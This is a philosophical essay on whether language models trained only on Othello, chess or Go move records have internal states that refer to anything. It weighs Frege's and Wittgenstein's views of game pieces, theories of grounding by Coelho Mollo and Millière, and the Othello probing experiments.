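Haugeland added further tests for systems that do more than mathematics, and one involves the senses. If a device produces a certain token whenever a rabbit runs past, it makes little sense to interpret the token as a report of a flaming giraffe. A model trained on move records lacks this kind of evidence, because its tokens come from a list and nothing outside the list prompts it to produce one token instead of another.

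### A knight and a tree

Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, applied a similar distinction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Lyre asked whether AlphaGo understood what it was doing, and argued that the answer depends on which kind of meaning one has in mind.

A symbol can have two kinds of meaning, functional role and external reference. A chess piece has the functional role of a knight because it looks different from the other pieces and moves as the rules say a knight moves. The word "tree" has an external reference because it refers to trees. The rules of grammar determine where the word can go in a sentence, but not what it refers to.

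According to Lyre, Go stones have a functional role but no external reference, so the question of reference does not arise for AlphaGo. This is not a defect in the program, since Lee Sedol's stones didn't refer to anything either. A system that has mastered the stones' role in the game may not be missing anything.

Lyre's other examples are less straightforward. An earlier DeepMind program learned to play the video game Breakout, where the player hits a ball against a wall with a racket. People recognise the racket, ball and wall because they know real ones. The program received only pixels, but it may have learned which patterns are stable and how they behave. One of those patterns would then have something like the functional role of a ball for the program.

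Lyre thinks translation programs have indirect grounding, because they learn from texts by people who refer to things in the world. If so, a language model might have a kind of grounding that Go could never provide.

### The argument in steps

The case against using closed games to test reference can now be put as follows:

1. In a closed formal world, only the tokens, positions and rules make any difference to which moves are legal.
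2. Othello and chess are closed formal worlds.
3. So if a model learns only from records of random legal moves, it would receive the same records from any formally equivalent game that used the same tokens in the same way.
4. Formally equivalent games can differ in what their tokens stand for, and in whether their tokens stand for anything.
5. So the model would do equally well whatever the tokens stood for, and also if they stood for nothing.
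6. If a model would do equally well either way, its success is no evidence that its states refer to anything outside the game.
7. So success with these records is no evidence that the model's states refer to anything outside the game.

Step 3 mentions random moves because people choose moves for reasons that are not in the rules, so a record of a human game may contain traces of the players' skill.

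Step 4 requires an example of a game whose tokens stand for something outside it. Suppose two ice cream sellers both want to work in a district where three streets cross three others. They number the nine corners like the magic square and take turns claiming them. The first to hold three corners in a line gets the whole district. Their log of claims might read 5, 1, 2, 8, 6, 4, 7.

In this log, "5" stands for a real street corner, which would exist without the log or the rules. But the log is also a record of noughts and crosses, and only earlier claims affect which corners a seller may claim next. So tokens in a closed formal world can refer to things outside it, as long as those things do not affect the rules.

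This supports step 4, but it also shows that formal equivalence does not prove that the tokens have no referent. The digits in the log aren't enough to tell whether "5" is a corner, a square on paper or a number, but the sellers know that it is a corner. Similarly, a photograph of one identical twin fits the other equally well, but it is a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera.

The claim that the black king refers to nothing therefore needs separate support, which Frege's remark about Sirius provides. Astronomers use the name "Sirius" to talk about a star, but chess players don't use the king to talk about anything. This depends on how people use chess sets, and it would change if they started using the pieces the way the sellers use their digits.

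### What success can still show

Step 6 is the weakest part of the argument. A model that didn't track the sellers' claims could hardly have states about which corners were taken, so tracking them removes one reason for doubt.

Some notation helps to separate what an experiment can show from what it can't. For a model whose only contact with the world is its records, let R mean that its states refer to something outside the game. This requires that the tokens in the records have outside referents (T), that the model encodes the state of the game (K), and that whatever else a theory of reference demands is also in place (W). Then

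P(R) = P(T) × P(K | T) × P(W | T, K)

The records are the same whether or not the tokens have outside referents, so P(K | T) = P(K). Probes and interventions provide evidence about K but not about T, which depends on where the records came from.

For the sellers' log, T is certain. Suppose a researcher initially gives K a probability of 0.5 and W, given T and K, a probability of 0.4. Then P(R) is 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probes succeed and K becomes practically certain, P(R) rises to 0.4. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that step 6 is too strong as a general principle. Success can be evidence of reference when there is independent reason to think the tokens refer to something.

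If Frege's point about chess pieces also applies to Othello's discs and square names, then P(T) is 0 for Othello, and so is the product, however accurate the probes are. The conclusion in step 7 can therefore still hold when step 6 fails, but it then depends on the claim that Othello tokens have no outside referents, and formal equivalence cannot establish that claim.

The sellers' example also shows why better experiments on the network would not help. If their log and a collection of noughts and crosses games contained the same records, the two training files would be identical and could produce networks with identical weights. No test of the network alone could then reveal whether its training records came from ice cream sales or from games.

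## The view that a game is a small world of its own

Frege denied that chess pieces designate anything, but something can be referred to without designating anything itself. The name "Sirius", for example, refers to a star that designates nothing. In the same way, a player's thought or a network's state may be about a black disc on d3 even if the disc stands for nothing. Frege himself allowed that theorems about chess refer to its pieces. Someone who thinks of Othello as a small world can therefore agree with him about the pieces and still hold that the Othello network has states about discs.

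The best reason to count positions as real is that people can be wrong about them. After f5 f6, the disc on e5 is white. A player who has lost track of the flips may believe it is black, but it would be white even if both players believed that. People also discover facts about positions that nobody decided on, such as that exactly 54 can arise after three moves. Similarly, a bank balance exists only because of rules and records, but a customer can still be wrong about it.

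In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues call Othello "a simplified, rule-based world". But even if positions in the game are real, we need a theory of reference to determine whether a network's states are about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière provide one in their account of grounding.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The table gives their example, the word "dog", and adds a counterpart for a token in an Othello record.

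| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to | What it would connect "f5" to |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs | The square f5 |
| Sensorimotor | An image of a dog | A picture of a disc on f5 |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | Other moves, such as "f6", which can follow it |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" | Another player's habit of naming the column first |
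| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database | An entry in a database of openings |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. Harnad proposed tying words to the senses, but they object that an image of a dog is itself a representation, so a theory still has to explain what connects the image to dogs. Database entries raise the same question, and two speakers can coordinate their use of words only if the words already mean something to each of them.

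They allow a partial exception for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely of the inferences it permits, such as from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold". "And" doesn't refer to an object, so its relations to other expressions may be all the grounding it needs.

### Information and function

Coelho Mollo and Millière's first requirement for referential grounding is that a state carries information about its referent. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. The causal chain can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others, who had learned of it in turn. A language model trained on human writing adds another link to such chains.

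A representation must do more than carry information, since every effect carries information about its cause. A representation can also be wrong, so it needs a standard of correctness, which information alone doesn't provide. If a theatre's smoke machine produces smoke without a fire, for example, the smoke isn't wrong about anything.

The second requirement bases this standard on history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore failing at its function. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of signalling edges. They misrepresent what is there when they fire in response to Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which people see the edges of a triangle that isn't drawn. In a neural network, training has the same role as evolution because it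 preserves internal states that improve the output.

On this account, what a network's states are about depends on its training history, not only on its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would produce the same output, but its states would be about nothing, because no learning had given them a function. By the same reasoning, two networks with identical weights, one trained on the ice cream sellers' log and the other on noughts and crosses, could differ in what their states refer to.

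In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper, the reader Wojciech Kryszak objected that this standard is very easy to meet. Engineers also tune the internal states of a PID controller, a device that might keep an oven at a set temperature, to guide successful behaviour. But Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents temperature, since they hold that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything.

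### From predicting tokens to tracking a board

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two levels of function in a language model. Its *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and its *ultimate* function is whatever broader task it carries out by doing so, such as describing a situation accurately. The distinction responds to the objection that a network trained only to predict tokens might have functions that concern only tokens, since training rewards it for matching the text whether or not the text is true.

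Their main argument concerns chatbots, which receive further training on human judgements. If the judges prefer true answers, this training strengthens states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The Othello network had no such training, so its case rests on a more controversial argument about prediction alone:

1. Many different sequences of tokens can describe the same situation.
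2. A model can therefore save a great deal of capacity by encoding the situation instead of memorising the sequences.
3. Training favours efficient solutions, because predicting tokens well is mathematically equivalent to compressing them well.
4. So training can preserve a state because it tracks the situation, which makes tracking the situation the state's function.
5. Such a state is correct if it matches the situation and incorrect if it does not.

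Othello fits this description. After thirteen moves, each position already corresponds to nearly five game records on average, and the position contains what a model needs to find the legal moves. The network's proximate function is to predict the next square name, and its ultimate function is to predict legal moves, which it does by tracking the board.

Step 4 leaves some doubt about whether the state's function is to track the colours of the discs or only which continuations are legal. The two differ on a full board, where the colours no longer affect any prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't worry much about such indeterminacy, because they treat theories of content as scientific explanations, not as metaphysics. They could also say that the function belongs to the network's general way of encoding colour, which training shaped on earlier moves, and that this encoding keeps its function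 on a full board.

One of Li's experiments supports the view that the network encodes the colours of the discs. He reported in The Gradient that his team edited the network's activations to encode boards that no game can reach, such as boards with two separate blocks of discs. In a real game, every new disc touches an old one and no disc leaves the board, so the discs always form a single group. The network's predictions matched the legal moves on these impossible boards about as well as on ordinary ones. No game record leads to such a board, so the encoding can't just be a label for a group of records.

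Coelho Mollo and Millière's conclusion about games has been tentative since they first posted their paper in April 2023. In their blog post on the final version, which a journal published in February 2026, they still argue, "more tentatively" than in the case of chatbots, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough for referential grounding. They find this most plausible in formally constrained domains, such as board games. A game has a fixed set of pieces and explicit rules, whereas ordinary text is messy, so they don't assume that prediction alone would be enough for a model trained on the internet.

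### Are discs like the word "and"?

The exception for logical words is a problem for this conclusion. If "and" needs no referent because its meaning consists entirely of the rules for using it, the same may be true of a black disc. In Othello, a disc matters only for which discs it can help to trap and which can trap it. Relational grounding would then be enough for Othello, and the network's success would not be evidence about the kind of grounding that "dog" needs.

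The reply is that pieces and positions, unlike "and", are not part of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière class the state of the board as extra-linguistic, and the move records partly support this. Since "e5" never appears in a record, the colour of the disc there can't be a relation between the token "e5" and other tokens. A position also has parts, so a network can be right about 63 squares and wrong about one. Researchers can edit its encoding of that one square and check which predictions change. With "and", a network has nothing comparable to get wrong.

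This reply only partly succeeds. Myhill and Nerode's method derives states from the legal records alone, so much of what matters about a position is a pattern in sequences of tokens, even if it is not a relation between single tokens. An outside referent also has to exist independently of both the symbols and the rules for using them, and something can lie outside language without being independent of rules. Othello positions would not exist without the rules of Othello, whereas dogs would exist even if nobody had ever spoken. The reply makes it plausible that the network's states are about something other than tokens, but not that they are about something outside the game.

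### What makes the birdseed a board

The story of the crow and its birdseed, which Li credits to his colleague Martin Wattenberg, makes it seem obvious that the bird is keeping track of the board. After a move, the crow nudges another seed into place and then looks over the parts of the grid that could affect which moves are legal. It would also have to swap the seeds that stand for any trapped discs, though the story leaves this out. When one of the friends rearranges the seeds as a prank, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. Li grants that the crow may be missing a lot, including what makes a move good and what it means to play a game.

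The friends recognise the board by its shape, but the crow doesn't need the shape. It could keep its seeds in 64 flowerpots scattered around the garden, as long as it remembered which pots counted as in line. Haugeland's dominoes stood in for a solitaire board in the same way. The seeds are a board because they change according to the rules as the game goes on, and because the crow uses them to choose its calls. Rearranging the seeds tests whether the crow uses them, just as editing the network's activations tests whether the network uses those.

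If two friends use seeds on a windowsill to copy the position on a wooden Othello board, the seeds may be more than a representation of the board, because the friends could finish their game with the seeds alone. Similarly, when two people play chess by post, each has a set at home, and neither set is a picture of the other. A copy of an Othello position is itself an Othello position, whereas a drawing of a horse is not a horse. A network that encodes a position might therefore contain an Othello position without representing anything.

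After the prank, the crow's seeds no longer match the friends' board. The friends would say that the crow has the position wrong, because it was following their game. If the crow had been playing alone, the rearranged seeds would be a new position. The Othello network has no wooden board to follow, but it has a record of moves. If it encodes a black disc on e5 after f5 f6, the encoding is wrong according to that record, which Coelho Mollo and Millière can use as their standard of correctness.

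### Who matches the tokens with squares?

Two recent papers use the Othello network as an example of understanding, but they relate it to the board in different ways. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes understanding as a relation between an agent and a target system. The agent must contain an adequate model of some aspect of the target. The model must track the relevant property without memorising it, and the agent must be able to use the model to work out, at least approximately, what the target is like. "Bridge principles" must also connect the model's terms to those of the target. For Othello, one such principle matches the token "f5" with the square f5.

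*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the state of the board external and uses the term "state-of-the-world understanding" for models that keep track of changing facts. Its discussion of concepts has a clearer example of something external, the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The paper doesn't treat the correlation between the feature and the bridge as enough on its own for a concept. It also considers whether the feature helps cause the model's behaviour and whether the model can apply it incorrectly.

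The Golden Gate Bridge is an outside referent because it stands in California whatever anyone writes about it. An Othello position could pass the same tests of correlation, causal role and error without being an outside referent. The term "target system" is safer here because it doesn't imply that the target is outside anything. The paper that uses the term also takes examples from geometry and algebra. It warns that whether a language model understands language and whether it thereby understands the world are separate questions, which need different evidence and different bridge principles.

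But its definition requires only that bridge principles exist and doesn't specify who supplies them, yet grounding must not depend on an outside interpreter. In the Othello experiment, the researchers supplied much of the interpretation themselves. Li acknowledged in The Gradient that they took as known the rules and the form of the board, with its 64 squares and three possible contents for each. They trained one probe per square, so each probe had a square's name attached from the start.

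The researchers supplied the names of the squares, but the arrangement of the squares is at least partly in the networks. When Li's team plotted the 64 probes as points in three dimensions and joined those for neighbouring squares, the result looked like a cloth draped over a ball. Probes for an untrained network did not produce this shape. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that the models had learned the layout of the board.

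The records cannot determine the rest of the mapping. Reflecting the board in one diagonal swaps "f5" and "e6", and the new mapping fits the complete set of records just as well. So do the mappings produced by reflecting the board in the other diagonal or giving it a half turn. Together with the original, this makes four ways to match tokens with squares, and "f5" could name any of the squares on which Black can open.

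The name "f5" refers to a particular square because of how people use it. A causal theory can allow for this without an interpreter, because someone wrote "f5" when a disc was placed on that square, and the token reached the network from that record. This account applies only if a disc was actually placed there.

### A game and a match

A record such as d3 c3 c4 can describe either an abstract game or a particular match. An abstract game is a sequence of positions available to anyone, even if nobody ever plays it. A record of one can contain an illegal move, but it can't be false. A tournament record can be false because it describes a particular match. If White played c5 and the scorekeeper wrote c3, the record may still describe a legal game, but not the one the players played.

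A network could correctly work out from a record with this mistake that there is a white disc on c3. That would be true of the abstract position but not of the actual board in the tournament hall, so whether the network's state is accurate depends on which of these it is about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's causal requirement is easier to meet for the match. A player put a disc on a square, a scorekeeper saw it and wrote down the square's name, and the name ended up in the training data. The same sort of chain connects people to uranium. The board in the hall is also a physical object, a piece of wood that would exist without the record or the rules of Othello.

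An abstract position, by contrast, doesn't cause anybody to write anything. Its connection to the record is mathematical. This connection is perfectly reliable, because the record fully determines the position, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explain information as a correlation with causes behind it. If they let any reliable correlation count, the network's states would carry just as much information about any formally equivalent game, including one somebody might play with dominoes and baskets, so the requirement would no longer help to pick out Othello boards as the referent.

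The random games that made up most of the Othello network's training data were never played on a board, so there was no match for a scorekeeper to record incorrectly. But the program that generated them had to track the position to know which moves were legal, presumably as numbers in a computer's memory. Those numbers were physical, and they helped cause the tokens in the record.

A defender of the small world could therefore say that the causal requirement is met, though the causal chain behind a random game goes back only to the program's memory, whereas a sentence about uranium can be traced through writers and scientists to uranium itself. If the network's states refer to anything at the end of the game's chain, they refer to a few bytes that the program overwrote as soon as it made the next move. Probably few people who took the Othello result as evidence about meaning had this in mind.

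Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, where the chains do lead back to players and their boards. The case for reference to something outside the game is stronger for that network because of where the records came from, not because of anything a probe could find.

### Objects that depend on rules

In 1981 Haugeland called games meaningless when considered only as formal systems, but his later essay *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998) gave chess a much larger role. He argued that rules can constitute objects. A rook is more than a lump of wood, and it exists as a rook only where people hold the pieces and moves to the standards of chess. Players can still be wrong about what it is.

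Haugeland's explanation depends on two abilities. Players can recognise pieces and moves, and they can tell whether the rules allow what they see. The results of these abilities can conflict. Suppose a player sees both of White's bishops on dark squares, although no pawn has been promoted. This is impossible in chess, because White starts with one bishop on each colour and a bishop always stays on squares of the same colour. Before continuing, the players have to look again, check the score for a mistake, or find out whether someone moved the pieces by accident. If they accepted any arrangement, they would only be moving pieces of wood. Haugeland thought that this refusal to accept the impossible makes it possible to be right or wrong about chess pieces, and he used chess as a simple model of how science can be objective.

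With his account, the small-world view can include objects that depend on rules but can still prove the players wrong. The Othello network does not meet all of the account's requirements, however. Players can work out where a disc should be and then check the board, while the network can only calculate from the moves, so it can never find a disc where its calculations had ruled one out.

If someone feeds the network an illegal move, it will still predict the next one, even if it gave the illegal move a very low probability. In the random games, people enforced the rules of Othello by writing a program that made only legal moves.

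## The view that rules of use are meaning enough

Frege and the defenders of the small world disagree over whether a game contains anything for a sign or an internal state to be about, but both assume that a sign or state has meaning only if it is about something. Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected that assumption and developed his alternative largely by comparing words with chess pieces.

### Between reference and ink

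In *The Blue Book*, notes he dictated to Cambridge students in 1933–34, Wittgenstein restated Frege's complaint about the formalists. If mathematics were only dashes on paper, it would be dead, yet it obviously has a kind of life. It seems, then, that something immaterial must be added to the dashes. Wittgenstein answered that if we had to name the life of a sign, "we should have to say that it was its use".

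According to Landsman and Singh's *Is mathematics like a game?* (2025), Frege thought that a sign gets its meaning from what it refers to, and that people use the sign as they do because of that meaning. Wittgenstein thought that a sign's meaning is its use, as fixed by rules, so a pawn can have a meaning without standing for anything.

Wittgenstein was a little unfair to Frege, who had noticed this option. Landsman and Singh, following the Wittgenstein scholar Wolfgang Kienzler, point to a footnote in Frege's 1903 volume about the opinion that numbers are figures handled by rules, like chess pieces. Frege promised to examine this opinion later, and when he did, he complained that the rules give the pieces no content. The two men agreed about how chess works, but Frege wanted content in addition to the rules, while Wittgenstein thought the rules were enough.

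*Frege and Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (McGinn, 2024) traces Wittgenstein's argument for this view through his notes of the 1930s. Suppose the word "bishop" gets its meaning from a picture that comes to mind when someone hears it. The picture could stand for one particular bishop, for all bishops, or for a certain shape of wood, so it needs interpreting as much as the word did. Anything that accompanied the sign, Wittgenstein wrote, "would just be another sign". How the person goes on to use the word settles what it means.

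### How a bishop gets its rules

In December 1929 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann recorded Wittgenstein's remark that nobody can tell pawns from bishops by looking at the pieces of wood. The rules define the piece, and "a pawn is the sum of rules for its moves".

Gustafsson (2014), in *Wittgenstein on using language and playing chess*, finds a puzzle in the idea that a bishop is just a piece that moves diagonally. If someone moves a piece from f4 to e4, it could be a bishop moving illegally or a rook moving legally, and the players can't tell which from the rules for moving alone. They can tell because they know the piece's history in the game. It is a bishop if it started on c1, f1, c8 or f8, or if it began as a pawn and was turned into a bishop on reaching the far side of the board. The sum of rules that defines a piece therefore has to include the starting position and a rule that pieces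 keep their identity from move to move.

Chess depends very little on the physical objects used as pieces. Players who have only 31 suitable objects can agree that there is a bishop on c1 even though no object stands there, and then move it, capture with it and lose it. If an eggshell serving as the white king breaks, a silver dollar can replace it, and the dollar is then the king that started on e1, although the coin was never on that square. Two blindfolded players need no physical board or pieces. They have to exchange words, but Gustafsson notes that the words are not the pieces.

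A model trained on chess records is in much the same position as a blindfolded player. The records may give only the squares each piece leaves and reaches, such as c1e3. Such records never name a bishop, but apart from the starting position, they contain everything that happens to each piece. Blindfold chess is played without a wooden board and still counts as chess, so the lack of a wooden board in the random Othello games matters less to a causal theory of reference than it seemed to.

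### Truth in a game

Frege also objected that a chess position is neither true nor false. Landsman and Singh agree, and say the same of mathematical theorems. They describe mathematics as a "rhododendron" of games with many roots and branches, where each root is a different set of basic rules. Truth belongs to claims about what follows from the rules. If R stands for the rules of chess and p for a position, then p by itself is not true, but

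R ⊢ p

is true if some game played by the rules leads to p. They adapt a comparison that the mathematician Hermann Weyl made in 1926:

| Mathematics | Chess |
|---|---|
| Axioms | Starting position |
| Rules of deduction | Rules for moving |
| Sentence | Any position |
| Proof | A game played by the rules |
| Theorem | A position that such a game reaches |

In these terms, the Othello record d3 c3 c4 proves that a certain seven-disc position is legal, and c4 c3 d3 is a second proof of the same theorem.

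A claim of this kind can also be false. Suppose a chess diagram shows all eight white pawns on their starting squares and a white bishop on e3. The bishop is on a dark square and can't be a promoted pawn, since all eight pawns are still there, so it must have started on c1. But the unmoved pawns on b2 and d2 would have blocked it in. No game leads to this position, and anyone who says that one does is wrong, even if other people agree with them. Proving that a position is illegal requires an argument that covers every possible game, whereas a single game is enough to prove that it is legal.

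Mathematics is a harder case for this account than chess. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic has sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Many mathematicians believe that such a sentence is still either true or false, which would make truth more than provability. Landsman and Singh reply that people who call such a sentence true are relying on a proof in some stronger system, and so are again making a claim about what follows from rules. The problem doesn't come up in Othello, because a game has at most 60 moves and a complete search would in principle settle whether any given position is legal.

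The account is useful for the Othello network because it gives a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anything outside the game. If the network encodes a black disc on c3 after the moves d3 c3, it is wrong by the rules of Othello, whatever caused the encoding and however the network was trained. The same encoding might be right by the rules of another game. Landsman and Singh accept that correctness is relative to rules in this way. They point out that L. E. J. Brouwer, who rejected parts of ordinary logic, should still have granted that David Hilbert's theorems were correct by Hilbert's own rules.

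People who hold this view don't claim that rules explain everything. They need a separate account of how mathematics applies to nature, in which people draw conclusions inside a mathematical model and then apply them to the thing modelled. Applying the conclusions depends on a connection between the model and the world, which the rules of pure mathematics do not provide.

In his later notes, Wittgenstein himself required more than rules. He wrote that it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics, and that this use is what turns the game with signs into mathematics. Landsman and Singh reject this because so much modern mathematics has no outside use. But if the later Wittgenstein was right, someone could master every rule for manipulating numerals and still not be doing mathematics, and the comparison with chess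 would support much less than he had once hoped.

### Meaning from conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, take a similar view of language and use it to challenge the octopus argument. They say that Bender and Koller assumed, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning.

Some of their evidence comes from words that refer to nothing. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although there can't be one, and they can think about an aphid-sized accordion. They can also work out that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio, a grand old military post in the city.

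Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the concept of a postage stamp, which does have referents. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so they conclude that its referents cannot determine the concept. People know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept consists of its relations to payment, letters and delivery, and when credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. This theory of conceptual role extends the idea of functional role from games to thought in general.

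The stamp example shows that a concept is not a list of its referents, but a person might still need some connection to stamps, letters or money to have the concept. Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relations between concepts allow a person to work out what the concepts refer to, but this seems to require that some of them already have referents. The game of 15 has all the same relations as noughts and crosses, so the relations don't determine whether "5" refers to a number or a square.

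A few outside connections may be enough, though. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to each other. They also cite work in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their structure with the real one. In Othello, four ways of matching tokens with squares fit the records, and only one would be left once someone pointed to the real f5.

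Their position is more moderate than the title of their paper suggests. They call reference "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. On their account, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but has other parts. They compare it to people who knew about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O. Those people had a poorer concept of water, but the word still meant something to them.

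### What a chess model would mean by a knight

If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model trained on chess records could have most of the concept of a knight. It would need internal states that relate to one another as knights, squares and captures do in the rules. Probes and interventions are suitable tests because, on this theory, researchers should study how a system's internal states relate to one another. Chess would also be one of the easier cases, because the concept of a knight does not require reference.

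The model would still have gaps if it learned from random legal games written as bare moves, with no results. Some of these games stop because of checkmate, when a king is under attack and cannot escape, and the attacker wins. Others stop because of stalemate, when the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack, and the game is a draw. In the record, both kinds of game simply end. A model might encode which squares are under attack and so distinguish the positions, but nothing in its data would mark one as a win. It would learn how a king moves but not that the aim of the game is to trap it. Landsman and Singh concede that mathematics has nothing corresponding to checkmate, since mathematicians want to reach theorems and any legal position corresponds to a theorem. The model's version of chess is like mathematics in this respect.

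The theory also differs sharply from Coelho Mollo and Millière's, in which what a network's states are about depends on its training history. Piantadosi and Hill say that meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, so nobody can tell from its training data which meanings it has. Two identical networks would then have the same meanings, even if one learned from the ice cream sellers' log and the other from noughts and crosses. On this view it is a mistake to ask which game a network "really" learned, because the tokens mean only what the two games have in common.

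That answer works well for the network but poorly for the sellers, to whom "5" clearly means a street corner. A defender of conceptual role has to say that "5" has a larger role for the sellers than for the network, because one of the sellers will drive a van to that corner in the morning. But this larger role includes the corner itself, so it no longer consists only of relations between signs.

### Maps, territories and a regress

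In an online discussion of the octopus argument, one commenter offered chess as a counterexample to Bender, since a language model can learn to play well from nothing but the moves, as in a postal game. Another replied that chess has no obvious map and territory, because the pieces seem to refer to nothing. Language does have a territory, so success at chess is much weaker evidence about whether form is enough for learning a language.

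The first commenter answered that real people had played the games, which are the territory that the transcripts map. The commenter then asked what grounds the outside world. If the world doesn't need a further world to ground it, why should a large amount of text about the world not be enough? If it does need one, where does the regress end?

The point about the games is partly right, since a tournament record can misdescribe a match. But the commenter's test of understanding was whether someone who expects a player to castle can be surprised by a knight move, and that move is just another entry in the record. This differs from expecting a horse in the stable and finding the stable empty, because the empty stable is not more text.

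The regress argument fails. Signs need grounding because they are supposed to be about something, and a horse isn't about anything. The regress therefore stops after one step, when signs are grounded in the world. That the world needs no grounding doesn't show that text needs none, because text is made of signs.

The same commenter made a better point, that image files have no special contact with reality that text files lack, since a network receives both as strings of numbers. Wittgenstein similarly argued that whatever one adds to a sign is another sign, and Coelho Mollo and Millière object that an image of a dog is itself a representation. The commenter's point is a good reply to anyone who thinks pictures would be enough to ground a model. The model would still need a connection to dogs, but text might have one too, through the people who wrote it. That helps the case for language models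 more than the case for chess, because a chess record need not be connected to anything like a dog.

### Where words stop behaving like pieces

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars also explained meaning by rule-governed moves, and in the 1950s he distinguished three kinds. The first kind leads from one sentence to another, as when a person infers "this is coloured" from "this is red". The second leads from perception to language, as when someone sees a tomato and says "this is red". The third leads from language to action, as when someone says "I'll raise my hand now" and does so. Only the first kind has a clear counterpart in chess, where each move goes from one position to another.

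Chess players usually look at the board and pick up pieces, but the rules require neither, since people can play blindfolded. By contrast, a person who could infer "coloured" from "red" but could never pick out a red thing, by sight or in any other way, would be missing part of what the word is for. Wittgenstein's example of sending someone to a grocer for apples also connects words to perception and action, because the shopper receives an order and comes back with fruit.

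In *Some Reflections on the Sport of Language*, Lance argues that language is a sport rather than a purely formal game. A football is defined partly by the rules and partly by its physical properties. In chess, a shoe or even an empty square can serve as a bishop, but nobody can play football with a ball that the players merely agree is there. If Lance is right about language, mastering the rules of chess is a poor model for mastering a word, because chess loses nothing when its physical side is removed.

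Gustafsson finds another difference in what happens when people break the rules. The phrase "The Nile River is … long" normally takes a distance. Someone who says that the Nile is a fortnight long breaks this pattern, but people planning a trip by speedboat would understand at once, without first agreeing on a new rule. If a chess player moves the bishop from c1 to b3, as a knight would move, the opponent will treat the move as illegal and ask for it to be taken back. A chess model should give almost no probability to such moves, but a model of English that treated every unusual sentence this way would miss much of what people say. It is therefore doubtful that a fixed set of rules could fully account for what a word means, even if rules fully account for what a bishop is.

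Wittgenstein himself had doubts about whether use is enough for meaning. In notes from the early 1930s that McGinn discusses, he imagined knowing how people use a word without knowing why, so that it might be part of a game or a form of etiquette. He asked whether meaning is only use or whether it is the way the use "meshes with our life", and then wondered whether use isn't already part of life. The model that learned chess from random games has use only in the narrower sense, with no life for that use to mesh with.

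### Rules and the people who keep them

Lyre concludes that a Go stone's functional role contains everything essential to its meaning in the game. Later in the same paper, he raises a difficulty from Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so something has to determine which one a person is following. For Wittgenstein, that is a public practice in which people learn from each other and correct each other's mistakes.

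Wittgenstein illustrated this with a god who creates an exact copy of part of England that exists for two minutes. One of the people in it makes the same marks as an English mathematician in the middle of a calculation. Wittgenstein suggested that, given a different past and future, we might not call this calculating. Lyre takes him to mean that the man isn't calculating, since he belongs to no practice of mathematics. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it produces the moves but lacks the shared practice that makes them moves in Go.

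The Othello network seems to fare no better. Training corrects it for failing to match the game record, not for breaking a rule. When a record continues with one legal move, training penalizes every other move, legal or illegal. The legal moves end up more probable only because they appear in other games. Only the people who count the trained network's illegal moves as mistakes are applying the rules of Othello.

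The argument is less convincing about AlphaGo. The version that played Lee Sedol first learned from a database of human games. If translation programs get an indirect grounding from human texts, as Lyre thinks, it is hard to see why records of human Go should count for less. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, is a better example for him, although its programmers gave it the rules. AlphaGo also played in public against a champion, and experts argued over its 37th move in the second game as they would have argued over a human player's. Lyre sets aside the more radical doubts about rules and assumes that, for practical purposes, a machine can know them.

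He also thinks that a future system could become a real member of the language community, and that there would then be no convincing reason to deny that it is grounded. Suppose, similarly, that a chess club lets a trained network play by post, disputes its illegal moves and enters its results in the club table. Its moves would then be part of a public practice, even though its weights had not changed. For a Wittgensteinian like Lyre, this could be the difference between playing chess and merely producing the names of squares. On Piantadosi and Hill's account, joining the club would not change what the network's states mean.

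## What the Othello and chess experiments show

People who disagree about what a position is can still agree on how to measure whether a network tracks one. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on each of two sets of Othello games. The first set contained about 140,000 championship games from two websites. For the second, a program generated 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, plus nearly 3.8 million more for checking the results. Each network turns every move into a list of 512 numbers, called activations, and revises the list from layer to layer.

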